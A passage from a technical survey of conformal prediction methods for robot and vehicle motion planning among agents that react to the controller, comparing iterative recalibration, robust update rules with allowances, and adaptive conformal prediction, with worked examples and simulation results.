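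The proof also assumes that each calibration is exact. With a limited number of runs, chance shifts each new margin slightly, so the margins keep fluctuating around the fixed point even when $\delta$ is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove a corresponding result for retraining, which ends up in a small neighbourhood of the stable point if each round has enough data.

### Passing on the left or on the right

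Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{CP}$ is at most 1 under mild conditions. This is true if we measure change by the largest change in any run's error, because the margin can't change by more than that. But the Wasserstein distance is an average, so a large change in a few runs barely affects it. Suppose that 905 of 1,000 runs have an error of 0.2 m and 95 have an error of 1.2 m. The margin for 90% coverage is 0.2 m. If ten of the 905 runs change to an error of 1.2 m, the average change is only 1 cm, but the margin rises by 1 m.

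Errors can fall into two groups like this when agents choose between two ways of passing each other. Such a choice can also break the assumption that similar margins lead to similar behaviour. Binny and Dixit expect that assumption to hold when the planner's constraints vary smoothly, "without abrupt switching".

Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in a corridor. With a margin of up to 0.8 m, the robot fits through on the left, where the pedestrian dodges it and the errors require a margin of 0.9 m. With a larger margin, it passes on the right, where the pedestrian walks straight on and 0.6 m is enough. A team that starts at 0.6 m will compute 0.9 m, then 0.6 m, and keep alternating between the two. There is no fixed point, and $L_{MPC}$ has no finite value because changing the margin by a millimetre around 0.8 m can change both the robot's side and the pedestrian's response. Perdomo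 and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

Smoothing makes this problem harder to detect but doesn't solve it. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the margin eventually moves between about 0.76 and 0.82 m. It never changes by more than 5 cm in a round, so recalibration would stop under the weaker stopping rule with a threshold of 0.1 m. Yet whenever the robot passes on the left, its margin is at least 10 cm too small.

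The team could keep the margin at 0.9 m. The robot would then always pass on the right, where it needs only 0.6 m. A margin is safe whenever $Q(m) \le m$, and at a fixed point, where $Q(m) = m$, it is no larger than necessary.

### Two vehicles

Binny and Dixit tested their method in the two simulations described earlier, where calibrating once gave margins that were too large with two vehicles and too small with three. In the first simulation, each vehicle crossed a circle 10 units wide to roughly the opposite side, and only the ego agent kept a margin. A run succeeded if the ego agent reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

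The baseline calibrated once, using 1,000 runs to train the predictor and another 1,000 to compute the margins. Iterative conformal prediction used the same predictor and spread its 1,000 calibration runs over four rounds of 250. A second version, iterative split conformal prediction, also retrained the predictor in each round, with 250 runs for training and 250 for calibration. The target was to miss the true position in at most 15% of cases. The results come from 200 test runs per method.

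| Two vehicles | Collisions | Positions missed (target 15%) | Ego agent's deviation from its path | Average time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 0.12 | 6.1 s | 57.0% |
| Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.63 | 7.6 s | 90.5% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0.32 | 6.7 s | 96.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 0.29 | 6.8 s | 97.0% |

With the one-time margin there were no collisions, so the ego agent failed only when it did not reach its goal in time. Recalibration halved the ego agent's deviation and avoided most of those failures, but introduced a few collisions. Retraining barely changed the success rate here.

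### Three vehicles

The second experiment used a circle 15 units wide and a target of 10%. All three vehicles kept margins and updated them each round. The setup therefore resembles a fleet under one operator more than a car among pedestrians, whose behaviour nobody can recalibrate.

| Three vehicles | Collisions | Positions missed (target 10%) | Ego agent's deviation from its path | Average time | Success |
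|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 35.2% | – | 0.17 | 8.7 s | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 0.65 | 11.0 s | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 1.04 | 13.3 s | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 0.0% | 7.1% | 0.49 | 11.9 s | 97.0% |

Recalibration alone brought the share of misses down to about the target (the remaining excess is within the variation expected by chance for 250 calibration runs), but the vehicles took wider detours, and their success rate rose only with retraining.

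Binny and Dixit report that success rates improved by up to 9.6%. This is a relative increase, from 88.5% to 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points. With two vehicles, the gain was 6.5 points. Chance would not easily produce either difference in 200 runs.

Without retraining, the fixed point for three vehicles was unstable. The method met its stopping rule after about four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins began to change again, oscillating most with the least smoothing. The stopping rule had therefore detected only a temporary pause, and the condition $\delta < 1$ probably did not hold. Binny and Dixit did not estimate either Lipschitz constant, so they could not have checked the condition in advance.

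Smoothing can stabilise a fixed point if recalibration overcorrects, but not if it pushes the margin further away in the same direction. For a single margin, let $s$ be the slope of $Q$ at the fixed point. Smoothing replaces this slope with $(1-\gamma) + \gamma s$, and the process converges from nearby starting points if the result is between −1 and 1. If $s = -1.5$, each round overcorrects, and smoothing with $\gamma = 0.5$ changes the slope to −0.25, which is stable. If $s = 1.5$, increasing the margin leads to a still larger one in the next round. Smoothing with $\gamma = 0.5$ then gives a slope of 1.25, which is unstable, and the slope stays above 1 for every $\gamma > 0$.

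### People who meet the early rounds

The share of misses in each round shows how far the vehicles were from their targets before the method stopped.

| Round | Two vehicles (target 15%) | Two vehicles, retrained (target 15%) | Three vehicles (target 10%) | Three vehicles, retrained (target 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 16.0% | 40.9% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 3.0% | 11.9% | 12.3% |
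| 4 | 12.4% | 4.1% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

With two vehicles and no retraining, the method began with cautious margins and then shrank them too far, and collisions rose from none to 6.5% of runs before falling again. With three vehicles and retraining, the first margins did not contain the true position in most cases. Each of these rounds would have put other people at risk on a real road.

The retrained versions may not have reached a fixed point either. Between the third and fourth rounds, the ego agent's deviation fell from 0.40 to 0.29 with two vehicles and from 0.72 to 0.49 with three. Their good final results were measured on particular controllers that the convergence theorem does not cover.

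Cherenson and Panagou point out that this kind of analysis establishes convergence, not coverage after each update. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object similarly to an earlier iterative method, and add that convergence is not generally guaranteed either. By contrast, *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed for tasks such as approving loans, that keeps the risk within its limit throughout. The method starts from a setting known to be safe and relaxes it in sufficiently small steps.

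### Stopping close to the fixed point

In practice, a team has to stop somewhere near the fixed point. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, calculate how much this can reduce coverage. They assume that the total variation distance between the behaviour under two predictors is at most $L$ times the distance between the predictors. If a predictor is within distance $e$ of the fixed point and a team calibrates it on fresh data, the resulting regions have coverage of at least $1 - \varepsilon - Le$ at the fixed point.

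The same argument applies to a margin that changes after its last calibration. If the change is $\Delta$, coverage under the new margin is at least $1 - \varepsilon - L\Delta$. In the example with 99 errors, each extra metre of margin shifts the errors by a third of a metre, and the errors are spread over one metre, so $L$ is one third per metre. The step from 1.20 to 1.30 m can therefore reduce coverage by at most 3.3 percentage points, which agrees with the 87% coverage in the third round. A team that knows $L$ can use this bound to choose its stopping threshold.

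Feedback also increases the amount of data needed. If every calibration in the example came out 1 cm too low, the fixed point would be 1.5 cm too low, because each error carries over into the behaviour that the next calibration measures. In general, feedback multiplies a constant calibration error by $1/(1-L)$, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that factor. Mahrous and Di Pietro checked this in a simulation with a 90% coverage target. According to the line they fitted, bringing coverage to within two percentage points of the target takes about 200 samples without feedback, 525 with $L = 0.5$ and 1,290 with $L = 0.7$.

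They prove that if $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage at the fixed point in every environment unless its prediction regions contain every possible outcome. To prove this, they construct two environments that are too similar to tell apart using the available samples but have fixed points at opposite extremes.

This is a worst-case result, so recalibration may still work in a particular environment with a larger $L$. $L$ also depends on the scale used to measure the distance between predictors. For a margin, it changes if the team switches from metres to feet, so a threshold of exactly 1 has no direct meaning. The product of Binny and Dixit's two constants does not depend on the units, because they cancel.

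### Recalibrating in a simulator before each move

The early rounds harm nobody if they take place in a simulator. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, let a robot go through the whole loop before it moves. (Like Binny and Dixit, they abbreviate their method to "ICP", but the two methods are different.) The robot takes five steps:

1. Predict where the people nearby will go, and plan a path with zero margins.
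2. Simulate several times how the people would respond if the robot followed this plan.
3. Compute a margin for each prediction step from the errors in those simulations.
4. Plan again with the new margins, with a penalty for departing from the previous plan.
5. Repeat the simulation, calibration and planning for a set number of rounds, then carry out the start of the final plan.

Margins can therefore change with the situation. In one example, they grew while the robot passed through the crowd and shrank again afterwards. The simulations can run on an ordinary graphics card within the time the robot has before its next move. Binny and Dixit's method, by contrast, computes one set of margins for all encounters.

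Huang and colleagues tested the method among 5 to 20 simulated people, with 100 runs per setting. The robot predicted 1.25 seconds ahead in five steps and allowed a 5% failure probability at each step, so the predicted regions should contain a person's position at all five steps at least 75% of the time. The table gives results for crowds of ten when the robot carried out five steps before planning again.

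| Method | Coverage (target 75%) | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, without predictions | – | 99% | 17.5 s |
| Margins calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot | 85% | 99% | 11.4 s |
| Margins adjusted during the run from recent errors | 91% | 98% | 11.7 s |
| Interaction-aware conformal prediction, three rounds | 93% | 98% | 11.1 s |

The simulated responses improved coverage, but margins calculated without considering the robot also comfortably met the target and led to about as many successful runs. The shift in behaviour was evidently too small in this test to make the older method fail. The number of rounds hardly mattered, since coverage was 93% after one, three or ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their use of ORCA, the reciprocal avoidance rule, for the people in both the robot's simulator and the test, which gave the robot an almost perfect model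 of the crowd.

Real people do not follow ORCA, so the margins may settle on values that suit the simulated crowd but are wrong for the real one. More rounds in the simulator cannot reveal this error.

The safety theorem applies only if the plan has converged and the optimisation has a solution. Huang and colleagues do not give conditions under which it will converge. For $N$ people and $T$ prediction steps, the theorem guarantees that the robot avoids everyone with probability at least $1 - \alpha N T$, where $\alpha$ is the failure probability per step. With ten people, five steps and $\alpha = 0.05$, this lower bound is −1.5, so it guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee would need $\alpha = 0.001$.

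The calibration also pools the errors of everyone in a scene as if they were exchangeable. But people in the same scene react to one another and to the same robot, so their errors tend to be large or small together. In the extreme case where everybody in a simulation has the same error, two simulations give only two data points, however many people they contain. The larger of those two errors has only a two-thirds chance of covering the error in a third simulation. In the crowds of ten, coverage was still 93% with two simulations, so the dependence was probably weak there. It could be much stronger in a narrow corridor, where one person's hesitation holds up everyone behind.

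## Keeping the guarantee through every controller update

Recalibrating in rounds gives no guarantee until the margin settles, so the people who meet the car in the early rounds bear the risk. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by adding an allowance to each newly measured margin for the largest effect the coming update could have on the other agents. Each new controller therefore has its guarantee before anyone meets it. Computing the allowance requires an upper limit on how strongly the other agents respond.

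### From a change of margin to a change in the errors

The margin here is a radius $r$ around the other agent's whole predicted path. The planner has to stay clear of every path inside that tube, and it produces a plan $\pi(r)$, a list of commands for the next few seconds. Suppose a team has driven with radius $r_{\text{old}}$ and wants to switch to $r_{\text{new}}$. The switch affects the prediction errors in three steps:

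1. The plan changes. No command changes by more than $L\,\lvert r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}\rvert$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the planner.
2. The other agent responds. If no command changes by more than $c$, the same person with the same intentions is never more than $\beta c$ from where they would have been.
3. The error score changes, but by no more than the person's path does, because the score is the largest distance between that path and a fixed prediction.

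If $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ are the scores of the same encounter under the two controllers, then

$$\lvert R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}} \rvert \le \kappa\, \lvert r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} \rvert, \qquad \kappa = \beta L .$$

For example, suppose $L$ is 0.2 m/s per metre of radius and $\beta$ is 2 m per m/s, so $\kappa = 0.4$. If the team cuts the radius by half a metre, each speed command changes by at most 0.1 m/s, the pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.2 m, and each error grows by at most 0.2 m.

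The constant $\beta$ is an upper limit on the kind of sensitivity that matched encounters measure. It limits only the size of the response, so the team doesn't need to know whether the pedestrian will become easier or harder to predict.

### Adversarially robust conformal prediction

Gendler and colleagues introduced adversarially robust conformal prediction in 2022 for data that an opponent may have altered within some limit. If no alteration can raise an error score by more than $M$, adding $M$ to the conformal bound preserves its coverage. Whenever the original score is at most $q$, the altered score is at most $q + M$, so the altered score is at least as likely to fall within the new bound as the original score was to fall within the old one.

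Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace the opponent with the controller update and set $M = \kappa\,\lvert r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}\rvert$. In the earlier example with 99 errors, a new controller added 0.3 m to every error, and a correction based on total variation distance failed because it required a level of 120%. A team that knows no error can grow by more than 0.3 m can add 0.3 m to the old margin of 0.90 m and get 1.20 m, which is exactly what the new controller needs. Such a bound is harder to obtain, though, because it must hold in every encounter.

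### The update rule

Let $q$ be the conformal bound that the team measures while driving with $r_{\text{old}}$. The new radius must satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\, \lvert r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} \rvert .$$

The new radius appears on both sides, since it determines how large the update is and therefore how large the allowance must be. If $q \le r_{\text{old}}$, the radius can shrink. The absolute value is then $r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}}$, and collecting terms gives $(1+\kappa)\,r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa r_{\text{old}}$. If $q > r_{\text{old}}$, the radius has to grow, and the same algebra gives $(1-\kappa)\,r_{\text{new}} \ge q - \kappa r_{\text{old}}$. For $\kappa < 1$, the smallest permitted radius is therefore

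$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q + \kappa r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q \le r_{\text{old}}, \\[2ex] \dfrac{q - \kappa r_{\text{old}}}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q > r_{\text{old}} . \end{cases}$$

In the quadcopter simulation, the ego quadcopter started with a radius of 8 m, and the first measurement gave $q = 1.31$ m. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the new radius is $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 = 3.82$ m. Changing the radius directly to 1.31 m, a reduction of 6.69 m, could have added up to 4 m to the errors. Reducing it by 4.18 m to 3.82 m can add at most 2.51 m, and $1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82$ m, which equals the new radius. Any radius between 3.82 m and 8 m also satisfies the rule, so a cautious team can take smaller steps.

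When the radius has to grow, it must grow past the measured value. If the radius is 1 m and the measurement gives 1.2 m, the rule requires 1.5 m with $\kappa = 0.6$ and 3 m with $\kappa = 0.9$. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more, growing the radius may enlarge the errors by at least as much as the radius grows, so no larger radius satisfies the rule. Shrinking the radius remains possible for every $\kappa$.

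The allowance makes a difference in the earlier example, where larger margins reduced the errors and a car driving with margin $m$ needed a margin of $0.9 - m/3$. A team that starts at 1.5 m measures a required margin of 0.4 m. If it installs 0.4 m, pedestrians respond to the closer car, and coverage drops to 53%. The update rule with $\kappa = 1/3$ instead gives the fixed point, 0.675 m, where coverage is 90%. The rule reaches this point in one step because the errors grow as fast as $\kappa$ allows when the margin shrinks. If the errors shrink along with the margin, the rule is more cautious than necessary.

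Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also offer a version that does not need the constant $L$. It tries different radii, computes the plan for each, and keeps the smallest radius that is at least $q$ plus $\beta$ times the actual change in the plan. This requires solving the planning problem many times per update.

### A guarantee with two probabilities

For a new radius that satisfies the rule, the theorem states

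$$P_{\text{runs}}\Big\{ P\big(R_{\text{new}} \le r_{\text{new}}\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon \Big\} \ge 1-\delta .$$

The inner probability is taken over the next encounter under the new controller, and the outer one is taken over the recorded runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that the recorded runs give a radius large enough to contain the true path in at least 90% of new encounters.

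If the planner finds a plan that avoids the whole tube, the car also keeps its distance with the same two probabilities. The planner can be left without a plan if the radius grows, but not if it shrinks, because the old plan still avoids the smaller tube.

The theorem covers one update at a time. Over 20 updates with $\delta = 0.05$, the failure probabilities add up to 1, so their sum gives no assurance that all 20 radii are large enough. A team that wants 95% confidence in all 20 can set $\delta$ to 0.0025 for each update.

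### What the outer probability costs in data

To obtain the outer probability, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the simpler formula for conditional coverage given earlier, which sets the level at $1 - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2K}$ for $K$ recorded runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $K$ must be at least 150 to keep this level from exceeding 1. The bound $q$ is then the largest recorded error at 150 runs, the 198th smallest at 200 runs, and the 939th smallest at 1,000 runs.

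Much of this data requirement comes from the formula. Cherenson and Panagou choose the rank directly from the binomial distribution, which requires only $(1-\varepsilon)^K \le \delta$. For the same two probabilities, 29 runs are enough, and with 200 runs $q$ is the 188th smallest error instead of the 198th. Both methods give the same guarantee, so a team with few recordings has no reason to use the formula.

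The team has to collect a new set of runs for every update, because each guarantee rests on errors measured under the controller that the update replaces. This takes little effort in a simulator, but on a road, 20 updates at 200 encounters each require 4,000 encounters.

### The car and the quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones in the two simulations described earlier. In the first, a pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and veered away from the car at up to 1 m/s, and the car had to stay at least 0.8 m away for five seconds. They simulated 1,000 encounters per update. In the second, the ego quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 flights per update and another 100 to check coverage. Both simulations had a 90% coverage target.

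| Method | Car and pedestrian | Quadcopters |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule, closed form | Settles near 0.78 m, coverage stays at the target | Falls from 8 m to about 1 m, coverage above 90% |
| Update rule, by search | Settles at the same radius | Not run, because of the computing cost |
| Recalibrate without an allowance | Coverage near zero in early rounds, then recovers | No collapse in coverage, but less progress |
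| Measure once, keep the allowance | Coverage near zero | Stays at 1.31 m, less progress |
| Measure once, without interaction | About 0.54 m, coverage near zero | Stays at 1.31 m, less progress |

The car results show that the method needs both the allowance and new measurements. The first updates overshoot without the allowance. The allowance alone is not enough because it covers only the latest change of radius, so it shrinks towards zero as the steps become smaller, even though the pedestrian's behaviour has by then moved far from what the team first measured.

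After three updates, the search gave a radius of about 0.80 m and the closed form 0.78 m. This is puzzling because the closed form replaces the actual change in the plan with an upper limit, so the search should never need a larger radius. The two versions had collected different data by then, which may explain the gap, but it could also mean that the closed form used too small a value of $\kappa$.

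No quadcopters collided under any method, so this experiment cannot show that the allowance prevents collisions. It does show the benefit of a smaller radius, since the ego quadcopter's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68 as the radius fell. After five updates the radius was 1.02 m. The rule would have given 1.36 m by then if the measurement had stayed at 1.31 m, so the other quadcopters must have become more predictable as the ego quadcopter flew more directly.

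The guarantee is also weaker for all five neighbours together than for each one alone. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute $q$ for each neighbour and use the largest value for all five. Each neighbour then stays in its tube with probability at least 90%, but the probability that all five stay in theirs could be as low as 50%. Coverage was probably high in practice because, with 200 flights, each $q$ was nearly the largest recorded error. A team can get a joint guarantee of 90% by using the largest error of any neighbour as the score for each flight.

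### Convergence

The convergence theorem requires $\kappa < 1/3$. Its proof shows that, apart from calibration error, each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, which is below 1 only when $\kappa < 1/3$. The quadcopter experiment used $\kappa = 0.6$, for which the factor is 3, so the theorem does not explain why the radius settled there.

The large factor comes from the case where the radius grows. When the radius shrinks, the factor is $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, or 0.75 for $\kappa = 0.6$. With exact calibration and any $\kappa$ below 1, a radius that starts above the fixed point $r^*$ would keep shrinking towards it and never pass it. This is because the required margin at radius $r$ differs from $r^*$ by at most $\kappa(r - r^*)$, so the measurement is always below the current radius and the allowance is large enough to keep the new radius at or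 above $r^*$.

Real calibration measurements fluctuate, however, so near the fixed point one will sometimes exceed the current radius. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the rule then increases the radius by 2.5 times the excess. This reduces progress but does not break the safety guarantee, which requires only a valid $\kappa$ and a new radius that satisfies the rule.

Recalibrating without an allowance should lead to the same fixed point, because there is only one when $\kappa < 1$. In the quadcopter simulation, however, it ended at a larger radius than the update rule did. This may be due to calibration noise, or the method may not have converged, or the neighbours may have responded more strongly than $\kappa = 0.6$ allows.

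### The first radius

During the first batch of runs, the safety of the people who meet the car depends on the starting radius being large enough. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough to be valid for any controller the car might run. Later guarantees do not depend on this choice, since each uses only the runs recorded just before it.

On a busy street, a very large radius may leave the planner with no feasible path. The car can still stand at the kerb and record how people walk past. But the first update then takes it from standing still to driving, so $\kappa$ has to bound how much pedestrians' behaviour changes between the two.

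### Smooth responses and long horizons

The method needs both Lipschitz constants to exist. A hesitant pedestrian may wait for one car but cross in front of a slightly slower one, and no finite $\beta$ can bound that jump, as the game-theoretic models of best responses also showed. The planner may likewise have no finite $L$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that $L$ exists when the planning problem is convex and has a single, well-behaved solution. Avoiding a pedestrian is not convex, because the car can pass on either side, and it may switch sides as abruptly as the delivery robot in the corridor did.

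Even the simulated pedestrian, who always moves directly away from the car, has a finite $\beta$ only while the two stay apart. If the car may drive straight at the pedestrian, no finite $\beta$ exists, because moving the car a millimetre to one side would decide which way the pedestrian goes.

If 2% of encounters break the limit set by $\kappa$, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points, because the argument still holds for the rest. A team could therefore measure the change in error per metre of radius in matched encounters, use the largest ratio it finds, and accept that some people will exceed it. However, the encounters can't be matched exactly, because no person can meet both controllers in the same state of mind.

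When both constants exist, $\beta$ can still be too large to use. Its formula follows a change in the commands through the motion of both agents:

$$\beta = \big(L_{Yx} A + L_{Yu}\big) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{Yy}^{\,t}, \qquad A = L_{Xu} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{Xx}^{\,t} .$$

Each $L$ with two subscripts is the Lipschitz constant of one agent's next state with respect to one input. The capital subscript is the agent, $X$ for the car and $Y$ for the pedestrian, and the lowercase subscript is the input. $A$ is how far the car's position can shift per unit of change in its commands. If $L_{Yy}$ is above 1, the sum for the pedestrian grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$.

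In the car simulation, a time step is 0.1 s and the commands are velocities, so $L_{Xx} = 1$, $L_{Xu} = 0.1$ and, over 50 steps, $A = 5$. If the two agents stay at least 0.8 m apart, the simulated pedestrian has $L_{Yx} \approx 0.076$, $L_{Yy} \approx 1.076$ and $L_{Yu} = 0$. The formula gives a $\beta$ of about 190 m per m/s. With this $\beta$, a change of 0.1 m/s in the car's commands could move the pedestrian by 19 m in five seconds, although the car can never push this pedestrian faster than 1 m/s. Over 25 steps, $\beta$ would be about 13.

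Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too conservative and suggest estimating the constants instead. They run the planner with a range of radii, record how the plans and the other agents' paths change, and use the steepest slopes as the estimates. Under some conditions, these are valid upper bounds with a known confidence $1-\delta_\beta$, and the outer probability of the guarantee drops from $1-\delta$ to $1-\delta-\delta_\beta$.

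On a real road, this brings back the original problem, because the team would have to drive with small radii before it knows that they are safe. In a simulator the team can try small radii freely, but the slopes describe how simulated people respond. The team could instead estimate $\kappa$ from the radii it has already used and move to smaller ones in short steps. This assumes that people do not suddenly respond more strongly once the car comes closer than before.

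No value of $\kappa$ covers what people learn between updates.

### Controllers that react

The proof treats a plan as a fixed list of commands that the car carries out without observing the pedestrian again. Model predictive control replans many times per second, so later commands depend on what the pedestrian does. The quadcopter simulation departs less from the proof, because its safety filter recomputed each command from the ego quadcopter's current state but used the neighbours' predicted positions instead of their observed ones.

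*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to controllers that react to the robot's own state at every moment. Besides control barrier functions, it covers control Lyapunov functions, which bring a system to rest at a target. The setting has no other agents, and the margin $r$ covers the error in the robot's model of its own motion. This margin is circular, like the acceleration margins described earlier.

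A small counterexample shows that calibrating only once can fail badly. A system has state $x$ and is safe while $x \ge 0$. In the model, a command $u$ changes the state at rate $u$. The true rate is $-(1+x)u$, so the command moves the state in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts.

The engineers first record runs with the constant command $u = -0.3$, starting from random states between 0 and 1. The model predicts that $x$ will fall, but it rises, and every run is safe. Over two-second runs, the 90% quantile of the model error is 1.34. The engineers then install a barrier-function filter with this margin. The filter requires $u \ge 1.34 - 0.5x$ to push the state away from the boundary. But this command actually pushes $x$ down at a rate of at least 0.84, and every run leaves the safe set within 1.2 seconds.

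The model error now exceeds 1.34 from the start of every run, so coverage is zero. Without a margin, the same filter applied to the original command of −0.3 would have issued only zero or negative commands at these states, and the system would have stayed safe. The example proves that a conformal margin can make a safe system unsafe, although few engineers would deploy a model with the wrong sign.

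The remedy is to use the same update rule with a new $\beta$ that also accounts for how strongly the controller reacts to the state. This $\beta$ still grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the main test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles that deflected its motion when it came near. With $\kappa = 0.3$, the margin settled within about two updates. The table shows the results after 20 rounds, from 500 test runs per method.

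| Method | Final margin | Coverage (target 90%) | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated without an allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Update rule | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The margins differ by only 6%, but coverage differs by 33 percentage points, so most of the errors must lie in a narrow range. Low coverage again did not lead to collisions, so any of the three margins would have kept the robot safe. The test does confirm that the rule preserves the statistical guarantee.

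Calibrating once worked for a simulated pendulum, where the resulting margin was nearly identical to the updated one and covered 98% of runs. In a third test, a quadcopter had to fly between columns. A large margin made it stop and start, which increased the model error and so seemed to justify the large margin. The quadcopter got stuck with the margin from a single calibration (0.671), but repeated updates reduced the margin until it could fly through.

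### Robots that update separately

Cherenson and Panagou apply the same idea to teams in which several kinds of robot each have their own margin. A change in one kind's margin can affect the errors of all the others. Their rule therefore measures the change $\Delta$ across all the margins together, and requires for each kind $c$

$$r_{c,\text{new}} \ge q_c + \kappa_c\, \Delta .$$

If no set of margins satisfies every condition, the team returns to its starting margins, which the method assumes remain valid. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so the method combines their errors into one score for each kind of robot in each mission. A mission with six robots therefore counts as one data point per kind, not six. The designer can let a fixed number of robots exceed their margins in each mission.

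In the first test, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together, and each margin covered the error in a drone's lifting force. Cherenson and Panagou calculated $\kappa$ from the controller's equations and limits on the disturbances, rather than assuming it, and got about 0.11 for the light drones and 0.32 for the heavy ones. They then simulated pairs of missions with identical random numbers but different margins, and no measured sensitivity exceeded the calculated $\kappa$. All margins started at 1.5 newtons. After five updates, they were 0.16 newtons for the light drones and 1.48 for the heavy ones, with coverage of 99.9% and 96.1% against a target of 90%. Calculating $\kappa$ this way was possible because the designers wrote the software for every robot involved, so the same calculation can't be done for pedestrians.

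In the second test, teams of three ground robots and three drones kept a formation while avoiding obstacles, with 300 missions per update. $\kappa$ was 9.4 for the ground robots and 10.3 for the drones, so each update could close at most about a tenth of the gap between a margin and its measured bound. Because the margins can never grow, the whole team returns to its starting values if even one measurement exceeds the current margin. Even so, the margins shrank over ten updates, and coverage stayed above 90% for both kinds of robot.

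Cherenson and Panagou also ran this test without any allowance. Coverage fell below the target after the first update, and more robots hit obstacles. In another version, each robot updated its margin from its own errors, with an allowance for its own change but not for the other robots' changes. Coverage for the drones fell below the target after the fifth update. In a third test, in which robots tracked a moving target, coverage for the ground robots briefly fell below the target level under the same version.

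Two companies whose cars share streets face a similar problem if they update their software in the same week. Each can allow for how people and other cars respond to its own update, but it made its recordings before the other company's cars changed.

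## Adapting, reweighting and other corrections for changed behaviour

Episodic robust updates need a fresh batch of runs for every new controller, and many teams can't drive 200 encounters after each software release. These teams can instead correct the margin while the car is driving or make better use of the recordings they already have.

### Adjusting the margin after every miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal prediction in 2021 for data whose distribution changes over time. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, built it into MPC. Their planner checks each prediction against what the other agent then did, and updates a failure level $\varepsilon_t$:

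$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma\,(\varepsilon - e_t) .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the target, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the true position fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. The next margin is the $1-\varepsilon_{t+1}$ quantile of the errors recorded so far in the same run.

Suppose the target is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.05 and the recorded errors are 0.01 m to 0.99 m, as in the earlier example, so the margin is 0.90 m. A miss lowers the level to $0.1 + 0.05\,(0.1 - 1) = 0.055$, and the margin grows to 0.95 m. Each hit raises the level by 0.005, so nine hits in a row bring the margin back to about 0.90 m.

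Over $T$ steps, the average coverage is at least

$$1 - \varepsilon - \frac{\varepsilon_0 + \gamma}{T\gamma} ,$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the starting level. In the example the last term is $3/T$, or 3 percentage points after 100 steps. The proof rests on the level staying within limits. Once it falls below zero the margin becomes infinite, no miss is possible and the level rises again. Since a miss lowers the level nine times as much as a hit raises it, about one step in ten must be a miss.

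This argument makes no assumption about where the errors come from. It does not require exchangeability or a limit on how strongly people respond, and it still holds if people learn. It uses only the errors from the current run.

The guarantee covers only predictions one step ahead, which is a twentieth of a second for Dixit and colleagues' planner. If a prediction ten steps ahead misses, the planner can detect this only ten steps later, when it may be too late to act on it. The theorem also assumes that the optimisation always has a solution, which an infinite margin would rule out. In practice, Dixit and colleagues cap the margin at the largest error physically possible.

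A long-run average can also hide a cluster of misses. At ten predictions per second, a planner with a 10% target misses about 3,600 of its 36,000 one-step predictions in an hour, even on a quiet street, because the margin shrinks during every run of hits until a prediction misses again. Most of these misses may be by a centimetre or two, for people far from the car. But the hour's average would still be 10% if 20 of them came one after another in the two seconds when a cyclist swerves across the car's path.

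A larger step size shortens such clusters. With $\gamma = 0.05$, three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to below zero, while with $\gamma = 0.005$ it takes 23 misses. But a large step size also makes the margin jump, which can leave the planner without a feasible plan. Dixit and colleagues therefore ran several step sizes in parallel and gave more weight to those with the best recent coverage.

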